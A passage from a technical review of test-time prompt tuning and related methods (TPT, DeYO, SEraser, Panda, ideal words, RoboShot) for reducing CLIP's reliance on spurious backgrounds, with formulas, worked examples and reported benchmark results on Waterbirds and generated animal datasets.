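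$$\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}\,\sum_{i\in S}p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i.$$

The logarithm is positive when the first class leads the average and negative when the second does. Crops usually have embeddings similar to that of the whole picture, so the step raises the picture's score for whichever class leads among the kept views. If that class is already CLIP's answer for the whole picture, tuning only makes CLIP more confident of it. The answer can change only when the kept views favour a different class, and tuning then helps if those views are right more often than the whole picture is. (With many classes and shared context vectors, this holds only approximately.)

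### Results on images with shortcuts

Ma and colleagues ran TPT on Waterbirds and on their own CamelDeer and SpiderCrab, the generated pictures of animals in each other's habitats. All results are for the ViT-B/32 encoder, in per cent:

| Test set | Average, CLIP | Average, TPT | Worst group, CLIP | Worst group, TPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.67 | 66.88 | 40.04 | 34.38 |
| CamelDeer | 83.20 | 77.67 | 66.40 | 55.33 |
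| SpiderCrab | 66.00 | 83.53 | 42.00 | 72.53 |

TPT lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.7 points on Waterbirds and 11.1 on CamelDeer, but raised it by 30.5 on SpiderCrab. Average accuracy on Waterbirds hardly changed.

Ma and colleagues propose a rival method, but their other results suggest that they probably ran TPT properly. On the difficult classes of ImageNet-A, TPT raised accuracy from 42.1% to 49.7% in their tests. This gain of 7.6 points is close to the 6.9 points that Shu and colleagues gained on the full set with a different encoder.

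If each generated set has two groups of equal size, accuracy on CamelDeer's easier group stayed at 100%, so TPT added errors only in the group where CLIP was already making them. On SpiderCrab, accuracy on the easier group rose from 90.0% to 94.5%. A general shift in CLIP's preference from "crab" to "spider" would have lowered accuracy on the crabs, so TPT did more than cause such a shift.

Ma and colleagues explain the losses in the same way as the four-view example. In one of their pictures, CLIP is more confident about the desert background than about the animal in front of it, so TPT tunes the prompt to fit the desert. Masking the background brought the worst groups of the two generated sets to similar accuracies, so CLIP's ability to recognise the animal on its own doesn't explain the difference between the sets.

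The result depends on how confident CLIP is about a crop of the animal compared with a crop of the scenery. Perhaps CLIP is nearly certain of "camel" when shown an empty desert, but less sure of "crab" when shown an empty beach than of "spider" when shown a close-up of a spider. Testing this conjecture would require counting which crops TPT keeps in each set. Waterbirds is easier to explain, because CLIP stayed close to chance on its worst group even with the background masked, so a perfect crop of the bird often gives TPT no correct prediction to reinforce.

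Ma and colleagues also tested TPT on difficult classes from two other datasets. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 29.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but fell from 12.1% to 8.7% on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. These are overall accuracies, and something other than the background could have caused the fall. For example, CLIP may need to see both the head and the wing to tell two sparrows apart, but it can still give a confident answer for a crop that is missing one of them.

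### Confident errors in the worst group

*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tested more directly whether confident predictions are reliable when there is a shortcut. It used a ResNet-50 classifier trained on Waterbirds and sorted the worst group's test images into four intervals by prediction entropy. Accuracy was lowest in the most confident interval. Heat maps for some of the most confident images showed that the network relied mainly on the bird when it was right and more on the background when it was wrong.

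In the worst group, entropy ranked these images less reliably than a random ranking would. This can be measured by accepting only the most confident predictions, recording their error rate, and averaging that rate over every possible cut-off. The average was 56.30%, while a random ranking would give roughly the network's overall error rate in that group, which was about 35%.

The paper's proposition explains how learning from such images can do harm. It describes each picture by a list $v(x)$ of factors between 0 and 1, such as how much the bird is shaped like a waterbird and how much water there is. A linear classifier computes the score $\theta\cdot v(x)$ and predicts $\hat y=1$ if the score is positive and $\hat y=-1$ otherwise. A step that lowers the entropy on picture $x$ changes the weights by

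$$\Delta\theta=c\,\hat y\,v(x),\qquad c>0,$$

and therefore changes the score of any other picture $x'$ by $c\,\hat y\,v(x)\cdot v(x')$. The paper calls $x$ harmful if the step brings the average scores of the two classes closer together. Averaging the change over each class and subtracting gives the condition

$$\hat y\,v(x)\cdot\big(\mathbb E[v\mid y=1]-\mathbb E[v\mid y=-1]\big)<0.$$

The entropy of $x$ affects the size of $c$ but not the sign of this expression, so a very confident prediction can still be harmful.

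For example, suppose most birds in a test set are on the wrong background. The waterbirds average 0.8 for shape and 0.3 for water, and the landbirds average 0.2 and 0.7. The classifier is confident that a landbird on water, with factors $(0.2, 1)$, is a waterbird. The left-hand side is $0.2\times0.6+1\times(-0.4)=-0.28$, so learning from this picture is harmful. For a waterbird on water, with factors $(0.8, 1)$, the left-hand side is $0.48-0.40=0.08$, so learning from the picture is helpful.

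The definition fits Waterbirds less well than the paper implies. In the test set, water is equally common behind both classes, so its term is zero. The landbird on water in the example would get a value of 0.12 and no longer count as harmful. But the step still increases the weight on water by $c$, which raises the score of every landbird on water, so the model mistakes more of them for waterbirds. A step on a correctly labelled waterbird on water has the same effect. The gap between the class averages does not capture this damage because only one group is affected.

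### DeYO's shuffling test

The remedy in the paper is a method called DeYO (Destroy Your Object), which checks whether a prediction depends on the shape of the object. It cuts the image into a 4×4 grid, shuffles the pieces and classifies the result. Shuffling destroys the shape of a bird but leaves patches of water looking like water. If $x'$ is the shuffled image and $p_{\hat y}$ the probability of the class predicted for the original, DeYO computes

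$$\text{PLPD}(x)=p_{\hat y}(x)-p_{\hat y}(x'),$$

the pseudo-label probability difference. If "waterbird" only drops from 0.95 to 0.93 after shuffling, the score is 0.02, and the prediction evidently didn't need the bird. If it drops from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is 0.60.

DeYO learns only from images with a low entropy and a PLPD above a threshold, which is 0.5 on Waterbirds. Among these, it gives more weight to images with lower entropy and higher PLPD. It then lowers the entropy of their predictions by updating the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The table compares it with other methods on Waterbirds, in per cent:

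| Method | What it learns from | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | | 83.16 | 64.90 |
| Tent | All test images | 82.95 | 54.14 |
| EATA | Low-entropy images | 82.38 | 52.38 |
| SAR | Low-entropy images | 82.60 | 53.41 |
| MEMO | Altered copies of one image | 82.34 | 50.47 |
| DeYO | Low-entropy images that pass the shuffling test | 87.42 | 73.92 |

All the methods in the table lower entropy. Those without the shuffling test reduced worst-group accuracy by 10.8 to 14.4 points. Among them, EATA and SAR, which discard uncertain images, did slightly worse than Tent, which uses every image. DeYO, which includes the test, raised worst-group accuracy by 9.0 points. In a separate comparison of DeYO's components on Waterbirds, removing its entropy filter raised the result from 73.14% to 75.95%.

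A test with coloured digits gave the same pattern. Colour agreed with the class on 80% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Worst-group accuracy was 20.05% before adaptation, 9.80% with Tent and 67.39% with DeYO.

These results are strong, but some of DeYO's settings were specific to the tests. DeYO used a learning rate five times higher on Waterbirds because the filter removed so many images, and a higher PLPD threshold for Waterbirds and the digits than for other data. The shuffling test also depends on an assumption about what is invariant, and it suits objects recognised by shape. When two birds differ mainly in feather colour, that colour survives the shuffling, so DeYO may discard correct predictions that were based on the right feature.

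### What carries over to prompts

These experiments differ from tuning CLIP with TPT in two ways that make the damage worse. The networks learned the shortcut from Waterbirds itself, and most of the methods keep their updates from one test image to the next. TPT discards the tuned prompt after each image, so tuning on one image can't harm the predictions on others. The proposition is about that kind of harm, so it doesn't apply to TPT.

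The weight update behind the proposition has a counterpart in TPT. Applying the step to the image it came from changes the score by $c\,\hat y\,\lVert v(x)\rVert^2$, which always favours the class already predicted. This applies to prompts as well as weights, because it only requires that the tuned parameters can change the score, as the context vectors can.

MEMO is the best evidence that the problem persists even when the model is reset between images. Like TPT, it adapts to each image separately by lowering the entropy of the average prediction across altered copies of that image. It had the lowest worst-group accuracy of the methods in the table, 14.4 points below no adaptation. But MEMO updates the network's weights, and tuning a prompt may be safer. When Shu and colleagues applied the same objective to different parts of CLIP, without selecting confident views, tuning the prompt gave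 the largest gain and tuning the image encoder gave the worst result. TPT's loss of 5.7 points on Waterbirds is also smaller than MEMO's, though the two figures come from different models.

There is also evidence from CLIP itself. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (Kim, Hwang and Cho, 2026) applied Tent to CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder on ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated weather to ImageNet photographs. At the highest severity, the adapted model's errors were concentrated at confidence levels above 0.95. Its accuracy was only 25.2%, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.400, which implies an average confidence of about 65%. The paper plots these errors against those of its own method but not against those of unadapted CLIP, so it is unclear how much of the overconfidence Tent added.

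Accuracy in their tests depended strongly on the type of corruption:

| Corruption | CLIP (%) | Tent (%) | TPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 11.1 | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| Shot noise | 12.5 | 5.7 | 9.4 |
| Snow | 32.4 | 33.5 | 34.0 |
| Frost | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| Mean of all 15 | 24.5 | 25.2 | 24.9 |

Under heavy noise, CLIP is nearly always wrong, and both methods reduced its accuracy further. With snow and frost, where it is right more often, both helped a little. TPT's loss on the CUB-200 classes, which also started near 12%, fits this pattern. The shortcut results don't fit it, because TPT hurt the worst group of CamelDeer, which started at 66.40%, and helped the worst group of SpiderCrab, which started at 42.00%. Low starting accuracy is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't predict how tuning will affect a group with misleading backgrounds.

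Kim and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by adding a second goal to the objective. Individual predictions should still be confident, but the average prediction over a batch of different images should be spread across the classes, which keeps CLIP from giving most images the same label. Together with a filter that leaves out the least reliable images, this lowered Tent's calibration error from 0.400 to 0.101 and raised accuracy from 25.2% to 33.8%. The second goal needs many different images at once, but TPT tunes the prompt on a single image, whose views should all have the same label.

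### Choosing better views

If the trouble starts with the choice of views, a better choice might fix it. Choi and Kim (2026), in *Dual-Modality Anchor-Guided Filtering for Test-time Prompt Tuning*, also argue that CLIP can be confident about background crops and that tuning on them reinforces wrong answers. Their method asks a language model to describe what each class looks like, combines the descriptions into one text embedding $t_c$ per class, and scores a view with embedding $e$ by

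$$\alpha_1\max_c\cos(e,t_c)+\alpha_2\left(1-\frac{H(p(\cdot\mid e))}{\log K}\right).$$

The first term is high if the view matches the description of some class, and the second is high if the prediction is confident. A similar filter compares the views with an average of earlier test views for each class. Together the two filters keep six to nine of the 64 views. The method then tunes the prompt so that its prediction matches a combined prediction from the prompt, the descriptions and the averages, whereas TPT only lowers the entropy.

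Choi and Kim report an average gain of 3.36% over the methods they compared across 15 standard datasets, measured in ordinary rather than worst-group accuracy. The filter could also let a shortcut through. The first term takes the best match with any class, so a crop of water may score well if the description of a waterbird mentions water. The class averages depend on CLIP's own labels, so each spider that CLIP labels a crab because of the beach moves the average for "crab" towards beaches.

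*Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) makes the crops less random. It argues that random augmentation can bring in spurious background and damage the small details that fine-grained classes depend on, so it uses the model's attention to decide which regions to preserve. It mainly targets images that an attacker has altered to fool the model. Attention may be an unreliable guide when the problem is shortcuts. In a heat map that Ma and colleagues made for a spider on a beach, CLIP focused mostly on the beach, so crops that preserved that region would also preserve the shortcut.

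DeYO's shuffling test could also filter TPT's views. A crop of water still looks like water after shuffling, so CLIP's prediction would hardly change and the filter would drop the crop. In the four-view example, that would leave the two bird-heavy views, and tuning would strengthen "landbird". The filter would require a second pass through the image encoder for every view, or 128 passes per image instead of 64.

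## Trials of tuning the prompt to ignore suspected spurious features

TPT reinforces CLIP's predictions on its most confident views of an image, so it fails when those views show the background. SEraser (Ma et al.) also tunes the prompt's context vectors for each test image, but it uses pictures that CLIP should not be able to classify, such as the beach without the spider. It tunes the prompt until CLIP gives every class roughly equal probability on those pictures, then classifies the original image with that prompt.

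### How SEraser works

For each test image, SEraser does the following:

1. Choose one or more auxiliary images, which show what should not decide the answer. For a spider on a beach, this could be the beach with the spider removed.
2. Classify the auxiliary images with the starting prompt, such as "a photo of a".
3. Change the context vectors so that the predictions on the auxiliary images move towards equal probabilities for all classes.
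4. Classify the original image with the new prompt.

The loss in step 3 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If $P$ is the prediction on an auxiliary image and $u$ gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$, then

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log\frac{p_k}{1/K}=\log K-H(P).$$

Lowering this loss raises the entropy $H(P)$, while TPT lowers entropy. Suppose CLIP is given an image of a bare beach and assigns "crab" a probability of 0.95 and "spider" 0.05. The entropy is 0.20, so the loss is $0.69-0.20=0.49$. The loss falls to 0.02 when the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and to zero when they are both 0.50.

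With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the first class on an auxiliary image with embedding $z_e$. If the difference $d$ between the two text embeddings could move freely, a small step would change it by an amount proportional to

$$-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\;p(1-p)\,z_e.$$

This is TPT's step for a single view with the sign reversed. It lowers the lead of whichever class the beach favours.

In the two-dimensional example from the discussion of theory, the beach is at $(0,2)$, a spider on the beach is at $(1,3)$, and $d=(0.2,-0.1)$ makes CLIP answer "crab". SEraser moves $d$ along the direction of the beach until the beach scores zero, at $d=(0.2,0)$. This is the same $d$ that corrected the label in that discussion, so a picture of the background supplies the direction that TPT lacks. SEraser still can't help when the animals and the beach lie on one line.

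Tuning can also lower the loss in a useless way, by making the texts for "spider" and "crab" nearly identical, so that CLIP gives both similar probabilities for any image. To prevent this in their tests with segmented images, Ma and colleagues add a second term that lowers the entropy on the part of the image to be kept, and they randomly alter the images. The full method therefore makes CLIP confident about the animal, as TPT is designed to do, and uncertain about the background.

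The auxiliary images come from three sources. The first is the background, when the object can be separated from its surroundings. SAM draws boxes around the foreground, in place of an expert who would mark the irrelevant regions. Without a segmentation, the auxiliary images are the four corner patches of an 8×8 grid, on the grounds that CLIP shouldn't decide from a small part of a picture. The third source is another dataset with similar-looking images that contain none of the classes. For a task about birds, these could be photographs of aircraft.

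### Results with segmented backgrounds

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, using backgrounds extracted with SAM. The last column compares the gain from SEraser with the gain from masking the background without tuning.

| Test set | Model | Before | SEraser | Gain (points) | Masking's gain as a share of SEraser's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 40.04 | 65.25 | 25.21 | 46% |
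| CamelDeer | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 66.40 | 91.60 | 25.20 | 83% |
| SpiderCrab | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 42.00 | 94.67 | 52.67 | 92% |
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 32.87 | 58.88 | 26.01 | 31% |
| Waterbirds | BLIP-2 | 28.19 | 34.74 | 6.55 | 105% |

Average accuracy also rose for the CLIP models, for example from 67.67% to 78.24% on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32. A method that only traded errors in one group for errors in another would probably not raise average accuracy. The gains are also far larger than the variation between random seeds, which was about one point.

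Masking alone accounts for most of the improvement on the two generated sets. SEraser adds only about 4 points on each, so these results mainly confirm that CLIP recognises the animals once something else has located them. Tuning adds much more on Waterbirds, 13.7 points beyond masking for ViT-B/32 and 18.1 for ViT-L/14. One possible reason is that tuning reduces the influence of the background that masking leaves inside the box around the bird.

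SEraser still leaves much of the Waterbirds problem unsolved. With ViT-L/14, it scores 58.88%, far below the 83.6% that Rubinstein and colleagues got from the same encoder with species names and no tuning. Better class names may therefore help more than better context vectors.

BLIP-2 benefited less on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy improved slightly less than with masking, and its average accuracy fell from 57.65% to 55.56%. In the first version of their paper, from 2024, Ma and colleagues also tested BLIP-2 on the generated sets. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 97.2% to 98.4% on CamelDeer and from 82.8% to 95.6% on SpiderCrab. The high starting accuracy on CamelDeer suggests that pictures designed to mislead CLIP can cause few errors in another model.

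### How much depends on the segmentation

SEraser, unlike TPT, received a segmentation in these tests, so the difference between their scores is not due only to their objectives. TPT also used only 32 augmented copies of each image, about half as many as Shu and colleagues used in their main experiments.

The first version of the paper makes a fairer comparison possible. It reports what each half of SEraser's objective achieves on Waterbirds with the ViT-B/32 encoder, in per cent:

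| Objective | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 67.67 | 40.04 |
| Confident about the bird | 71.85 | 51.09 |
| Undecided about the background | 68.12 | 48.96 |
| Both | 78.24 | 65.25 |

The version that only makes CLIP confident about the bird is close to what TPT would do if it were given the bird's location. It scored 51.09% in the worst group, compared with TPT's 34.38%. SEraser scored 30.9 points higher than TPT, so about 16.7 of those points come from using the segmented bird instead of confident crops, and about 14.2 come from adding the background term.

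The term that raises confidence about the bird gives almost the same result as masking (51.53%). As with TPT, lowering the entropy on a view strengthens the answer CLIP already gives there, so this term can't correct CLIP when it misclassifies the isolated bird. Erasing the background also helps by itself, but Ma and colleagues found that it makes CLIP less confident about the bird, which leads to errors in close cases. Together, the two terms gain 25.2 points, more than the 20.0 points they gain separately. This is the best evidence that the background term adds something to a good segmentation, although it comes from one dataset and one encoder.

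They also ran SEraser with no segmentation at all. They shuffled pieces of the whole picture to make the auxiliary image, and used the original picture as the part to keep. Worst-group accuracy is in per cent:

| Test set | No tuning | SEraser without segmentation | SEraser with segmentation | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40.04 | 48.78 | 65.25 | 35% |
| CamelDeer | 66.40 | 67.47 | 91.60 | 4% |
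| SpiderCrab | 42.00 | 64.27 | 94.67 | 42% |

Without segmentation, SEraser still beats TPT on Waterbirds and CamelDeer but falls behind it on SpiderCrab, where TPT reached 72.53%. It didn't lower worst-group accuracy on any of the three datasets, whereas TPT lowered it on two. That makes it the safer of the two methods here, but it loses most of the large gains it had with segmentation.

The gain on CamelDeer may have vanished because the confidence term now acts on the original picture. If CLIP calls a deer in a desert a camel, this term reinforces "camel", and the term for the shuffled picture has to overcome it. The shuffled picture also keeps the deer's colours, so the prompt may lose some evidence for "deer" along with the evidence for "camel".

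### Ordinary photographs

Ma and colleagues then tested SEraser on three collections of real photographs, where they used patches or reference images instead of SAM. Accuracy is in per cent, for the ViT-B/32 encoder:

| Dataset | No tuning | Corner patches | Random patches | Reference images | Corner patches and reference images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 23.2 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 41.2 | 42.8 |
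| CUB-200 | 12.1 | 26.2 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 28.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 42.1 | 47.4 | 47.0 | 45.4 | 49.7 |

Every version outperformed untuned CLIP. The version with both kinds of auxiliary image tied with TPT on ImageNet-A at 49.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet it scored 42.8%, below the 49.2% of RoboShot, which uses a language model to help adjust CLIP's embeddings. It outperformed both TPT and RoboShot on CUB-200.

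These figures mainly come from classes that Ma and colleagues selected because CLIP does badly on them. That can make a method look better than it is, because CLIP may do badly on a class only because it assigns another label too often. Suppose it labels 90% of the pictures of each of two sparrow species as species A. It is right on 90% of A and 10% of B. If a correction removes this bias and CLIP gets 55% right on each species, accuracy on B rises by 45 points, but average accuracy across the two rises only from 50% to 55%. A test on difficult classes would include B and could leave out A.

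Random and corner patches perform equally well on Tiny-ImageNet and almost equally well on ImageNet-A, but random patches are 4.7 points better on CUB-200. This is surprising because corner patches should do better if SEraser works mainly by erasing the background. They are more likely to show only background, while a random patch may contain part of the object.

### Erasure as a soft constraint

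Ma and colleagues regard the random-patch result as a strength. They argue that SEraser imposes a soft constraint, under which CLIP should not base its prediction on the auxiliary image alone but may still use what the image shows in combination with other evidence. The auxiliary images can therefore contain parts of the object. What they call a hard constraint would force CLIP to base its prediction on particular features, which does more damage if those features are the wrong ones.

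Whether the constraint is soft depends on how CLIP combines the parts of a picture. If a picture's score were just the sum of its patches' scores, a prompt that made CLIP undecided on every patch would also make it undecided on the whole picture. CLIP can still classify the whole picture because the corners make up only 4 of the 64 patches, and limited tuning may not bring even their scores to zero. The image encoder can also recognise arrangements that no single patch shows, such as eight legs around a body.

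The argument is weakest for classes that differ in one small detail. If two birds differ only in the colour of the bill, a patch showing the bill is enough to tell them apart, and SEraser would tune the prompt to make CLIP undecided about that patch. This problem seems likely to affect CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, yet random patches did best there. Perhaps few random patches show the decisive detail, or the benefits outweigh the harm.

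Erasing can also remove context that is useful. Suppose 95% of the animals photographed on a certain beach are crabs and 5% are spiders, and one blurred animal fits "spider" twice as well as "crab". The odds of a spider are then

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 2\approx 0.11,$$

so the animal is a crab with a probability of about 90%. Someone who ignores the beach would answer "spider" and usually be wrong. Erasing the background makes sense when unusual combinations are common or mistakes on them are costly, and much less sense when the background is reliable and the object is hard to see.

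CamelDeer and SpiderCrab can't measure this loss of accuracy because they contain only unusual combinations of animal and background. Each has 250 pictures of one animal and 250 of the other, with the crabs on white fishing nets that stand in for spider webs. A prompt that made CLIP always choose the animal the background doesn't suggest would get every deer and camel right, so high accuracy on these sets doesn't establish that SEraser has made CLIP ignore the background. Waterbirds is more informative because it also has birds on their usual backgrounds, and SEraser's higher average there suggests that it didn't simply reverse the shortcut.

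### A possible correction of class preferences

A test that Ma and colleagues left out of the final paper suggests another explanation for some of the gains. Their first version includes PACS, a collection of photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings of seven kinds of object. They argue that CLIP has no serious shortcut of the usual kind on PACS because it saw so many styles in training. Consistent with this, masking the background raised worst-group accuracy only from 59.08% to 60.71%. SEraser raised it to 68.73%, or 67.68% without segmentation.

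So SEraser can considerably improve accuracy on the worst group even when the background isn't the main problem. It may be correcting a general bias towards certain class names. If CLIP tends to predict "crab" for any image, it will also favour "crab" on a shuffled picture or a corner patch, and tuning the prompt until CLIP gives the classes similar probabilities there would remove some of this bias. That would explain why SEraser works on PACS without a segmentation, and why taking patches from the corners rather than from anywhere in the picture makes little difference on two of the three photograph collections.

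This is a conjecture, and it can't explain everything. On CamelDeer, nearly all of the gain depended on the segmentation, which would be odd if tuning mainly corrected a fixed preference. One could test the idea by counting how often CLIP predicts each class before and after tuning, or by tuning on plain grey images, which contain neither object nor background. If grey images gave most of the gain on CUB-200, SEraser's success there would be little evidence about shortcuts.

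### Panda

Deng, Bao and colleagues (2026) designed *Panda* to correct such preferences directly. They focus on image corruptions such as noise and blur, which make CLIP assign too many pictures to a few classes. They call this prediction bias and measure it by comparing the true mix of classes with the mix that CLIP predicts. Like SEraser, Panda uses pictures in which it has destroyed the object, but it changes the image embeddings rather than the prompt.

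Panda works on a batch of pictures, 100 by default. It cuts each into 49 square patches, mixes the patches of all the pictures and assembles ten new pictures from them. These still contain the noise or blur but no recognisable objects. Panda then averages their embeddings to get $\bar n$ and replaces the embedding $v_i$ of each original picture with

$$d_i=v_i-\beta\bar n,$$

where $\beta$ sets how much to subtract. The new score for a class with text embedding $t_c$ is

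$$d_i\cdot t_c=v_i\cdot t_c-\beta\,(\bar n\cdot t_c).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $i$, so within a batch Panda subtracts the same amount from a given class's score for every picture. It subtracts the most from the classes that best match the scrambled pictures.

Suppose a picture of a spider on a beach scores 0.28 for "spider" and 0.29 for "crab". Suppose also that the other pictures in the batch show beaches, and that their scrambled patches score 0.18 for "spider" and 0.22 for "crab". With $\beta=0.5$, the new scores are 0.19 for "spider" and 0.18 for "crab", so CLIP correctly labels the picture "spider".

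This wouldn't work on Waterbirds, where some pictures have water backgrounds and others have land. A landbird on water needs a lower score for "waterbird", and a waterbird on land needs a lower score for "landbird". Panda makes the same correction to both pictures, so a correction that helps one hurts the other. SEraser makes a separate correction for each picture, which is necessary when the backgrounds differ.

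Deng and colleagues also give a simple model of when subtraction helps. The embedding is a single number, the sum of a part that determines the class and an independent part due to the corruption, which is $s$ times as large. The scrambled pictures are unrelated to the class part and have a correlation of $r$ with the corruption part. Accuracy is then

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\left(\frac{1}{s\sqrt{1-r^2+(\beta-r)^2}}\right).$$

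With $s=1$ and no subtraction ($\beta=0$), accuracy is 75%. If $r=0.8$, the best choice is $\beta=0.8$, which gives 82.8%. Accuracy falls back to 75% at $\beta=1.6$, and larger values of $\beta$ make it worse than no subtraction. The result also depends on the scrambled pictures containing no information about the class. For a background shortcut, that assumption fails if the patches keep the animal's colour or texture.

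On corrupted images, Panda improved CLIP and all nine adaptation methods that Deng and colleagues combined it with. These are average accuracies over 15 types of corruption, in per cent (CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain small photographs from 10 and 100 classes):

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.0 | 31.8 | 24.5 |
| CLIP with Panda | 61.6 | 33.4 | 26.2 |
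| TPT | 62.2 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| TPT with Panda | 63.5 | 34.3 | 27.1 |
| Tent | 62.8 | 35.7 | 25.3 |
| Tent with Panda | 71.1 | 38.4 | 28.2 |

In comparing Panda with TPT, Deng and colleagues credit Panda with 71.1% on CIFAR-10-C, which is actually the score of Tent and Panda combined. Panda alone does slightly worse than TPT on that dataset and slightly better on the other two. But Panda is much faster than TPT. On the uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images, CLIP took 17 seconds alone and 18 with Panda, while TPT took more than 22 minutes. Ma and colleagues say the main limitation of SEraser is the time it needs per image. SEraser tunes the prompt separately for each image and needs extra copies of that image.

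One could apply Panda to background shortcuts by scrambling each picture separately, so that each gets its own correction. Deng and colleagues tried separate scrambling on corrupted images, and it did significantly worse than mixing patches from the whole batch, probably because the patches of one picture still carry information about its object, which averaging over a batch removes. SEraser without segmentation also scrambles single pictures and may lose accuracy for the same reason.

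### Independent tests

No independent replication of SEraser appears to exist as of October 2026. The closest is a comparison by Gupta, Das and Sethi (2026) in *BiPrompt*, a workshop paper that proposes an extension of the method. But they probably copied their scores for SEraser, and for CLIP and TPT without it, from Ma and colleagues, since every score matches to one decimal place. SEraser's results vary by up to about a point between random seeds, so new runs would almost certainly have produced some different numbers.

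*BiPrompt* also describes SEraser's loss differently. In its formula, the prediction on the original picture should match the prediction on a copy with a random part erased. Ma and colleagues' loss instead requires CLIP's prediction on the auxiliary image to be uncertain. These goals differ because a prompt that made CLIP always predict "crab" with certainty would satisfy *BiPrompt*'s formula perfectly but have the highest possible loss under the original.

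BiPrompt uses heat maps to divide the picture into foreground and background, because random erasure may remove parts of the object. It also moves the text embedding of each class towards the average of all classes, to reduce bias towards certain class names. Gupta and colleagues report that BiPrompt reaches worst-group accuracies of 66.6% on Waterbirds, 92.8% on CamelDeer and 95.4% on SpiderCrab. These are 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points above SEraser's, which is about as much as SEraser's results vary between runs.

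The method as described also has problems. Moving all text embeddings towards their average by the same proportion shrinks every difference between classes equally, so it can change the answer only if the embeddings are then rescaled to the same length. The background loss subtracts the similarity between the prediction on the background and the prediction on the whole picture, so lowering the loss makes the two predictions more alike, which is the opposite of the stated aim. The minus sign may be a misprint, but the comparison adds little to the evidence for erasing backgrounds.

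CounterAnimal would suit a test of SEraser, but no such test appears to exist either. Two studies from 2026 use the collection for related purposes. *SwordBench* tests methods that steer image embeddings, using the animals on common backgrounds for training and those on uncommon backgrounds for testing. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* pairs similar animals from it and trains classifiers on pictures in which each animal has only one background. Both use training images from CounterAnimal, whereas SEraser would have to work on each test image without training images.

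SEraser would probably gain less on CounterAnimal than on SpiderCrab. On CounterAnimal, even isolating the animal closed less than half of the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. CounterAnimal also has 1,000 possible answers, compared with SpiderCrab's two. The same few context vectors would have to equalize 1,000 scores for a patch of grass without losing the details that separate a jaguar from a cheetah.

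## Evidence from methods that change words or embeddings without tuning

SEraser is slow because it runs an optimisation for every test image. A faster option is to calculate the correction directly, by choosing different words or using a formula to remove the background's influence from the embeddings. Several methods do this with both encoders frozen, and some match or exceed SEraser's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. However, most of these methods require someone to specify the spurious feature.

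### Putting the background into words

The simplest idea is to mention the background in the prompt, so that CLIP chooses among four sentences such as "a photo of a landbird in water" and "a photo of a waterbird in land". Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, compared this with several earlier methods on Waterbirds. The figures are their own runs, in per cent:

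| Method | Worst group, ViT-B/32 | Average, ViT-B/32 | Worst group, ViT-L/14 | Average, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 41.37 | 68.48 | 31.93 | 83.72 |
| Background named in the prompt | 43.46 | 66.79 | 10.44 | 56.12 |
| Orthogonal projection | 54.99 | 69.19 | 58.56 | 86.31 |
| Ideal words | 60.28 | 79.20 | 64.17 | 87.67 |
| PerceptionCLIP | 59.78 | 82.50 | 54.12 | 86.74 |
| RoboShot | 54.41 | 71.92 | 45.17 | 64.43 |

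Naming the background barely helped the smaller model and made the larger one much worse. The two sentences quoted above contain almost the same words, and CLIP has trouble telling them apart. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that the similarity scores between pictures of waterbirds on land and each of the two sentences overlap heavily.

Ideal words, a method Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses similar sentences but averages their embeddings for each class. Suppose the text embedding for class $y$ on background $a$ is roughly a sum $o_y+c_a$. Averaging over the backgrounds gives $o_y+\bar c$, so the difference between two classes is $o_1-o_2$, which has no background term. The method changes only the text, as prompt tuning does, and it doubled the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 without any optimisation. So some text embeddings make CLIP much less dependent on the background,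 though an average of several sentence embeddings need not be the embedding of any single prompt.

PerceptionCLIP (An and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP to predict which background a picture shows, then compares the picture only with class sentences that mention that background. This makes its accuracy sensitive to how the background is worded. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues replaced a full sentence about the background with a phrase, worst-group accuracy with ViT-B/32 fell from 59.78% to 23.37%, well below that of zero-shot CLIP.

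Orthogonal projection (Chuang and colleagues, 2023) removes a direction from the text embeddings. If $v$ is a unit vector that describes the background, the basic operation replaces a class text embedding $t$ with $t-(t\cdot v)v$. Removing $v$ from the image embedding $z$ instead would give the same scores, apart from rescaling, as with the background concepts that Zhao and colleagues removed.

RoboShot (Adila and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to identify which features could mislead a classifier and which are useful. It then projects the image embedding away from the misleading features and strengthens the useful ones. No one has to know the shortcut in advance, but the result depends on the language model's output. In the original RoboShot results, which Hasanebrahimi and colleagues reproduce, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 35.8% to 54.8% for AltCLIP but fell from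 50.3% to 41.0% for ALIGN, another CLIP-style model. Average accuracy fell by 11.6 points for AltCLIP and 21.1 points for ALIGN.

### Projection and translation in two dimensions

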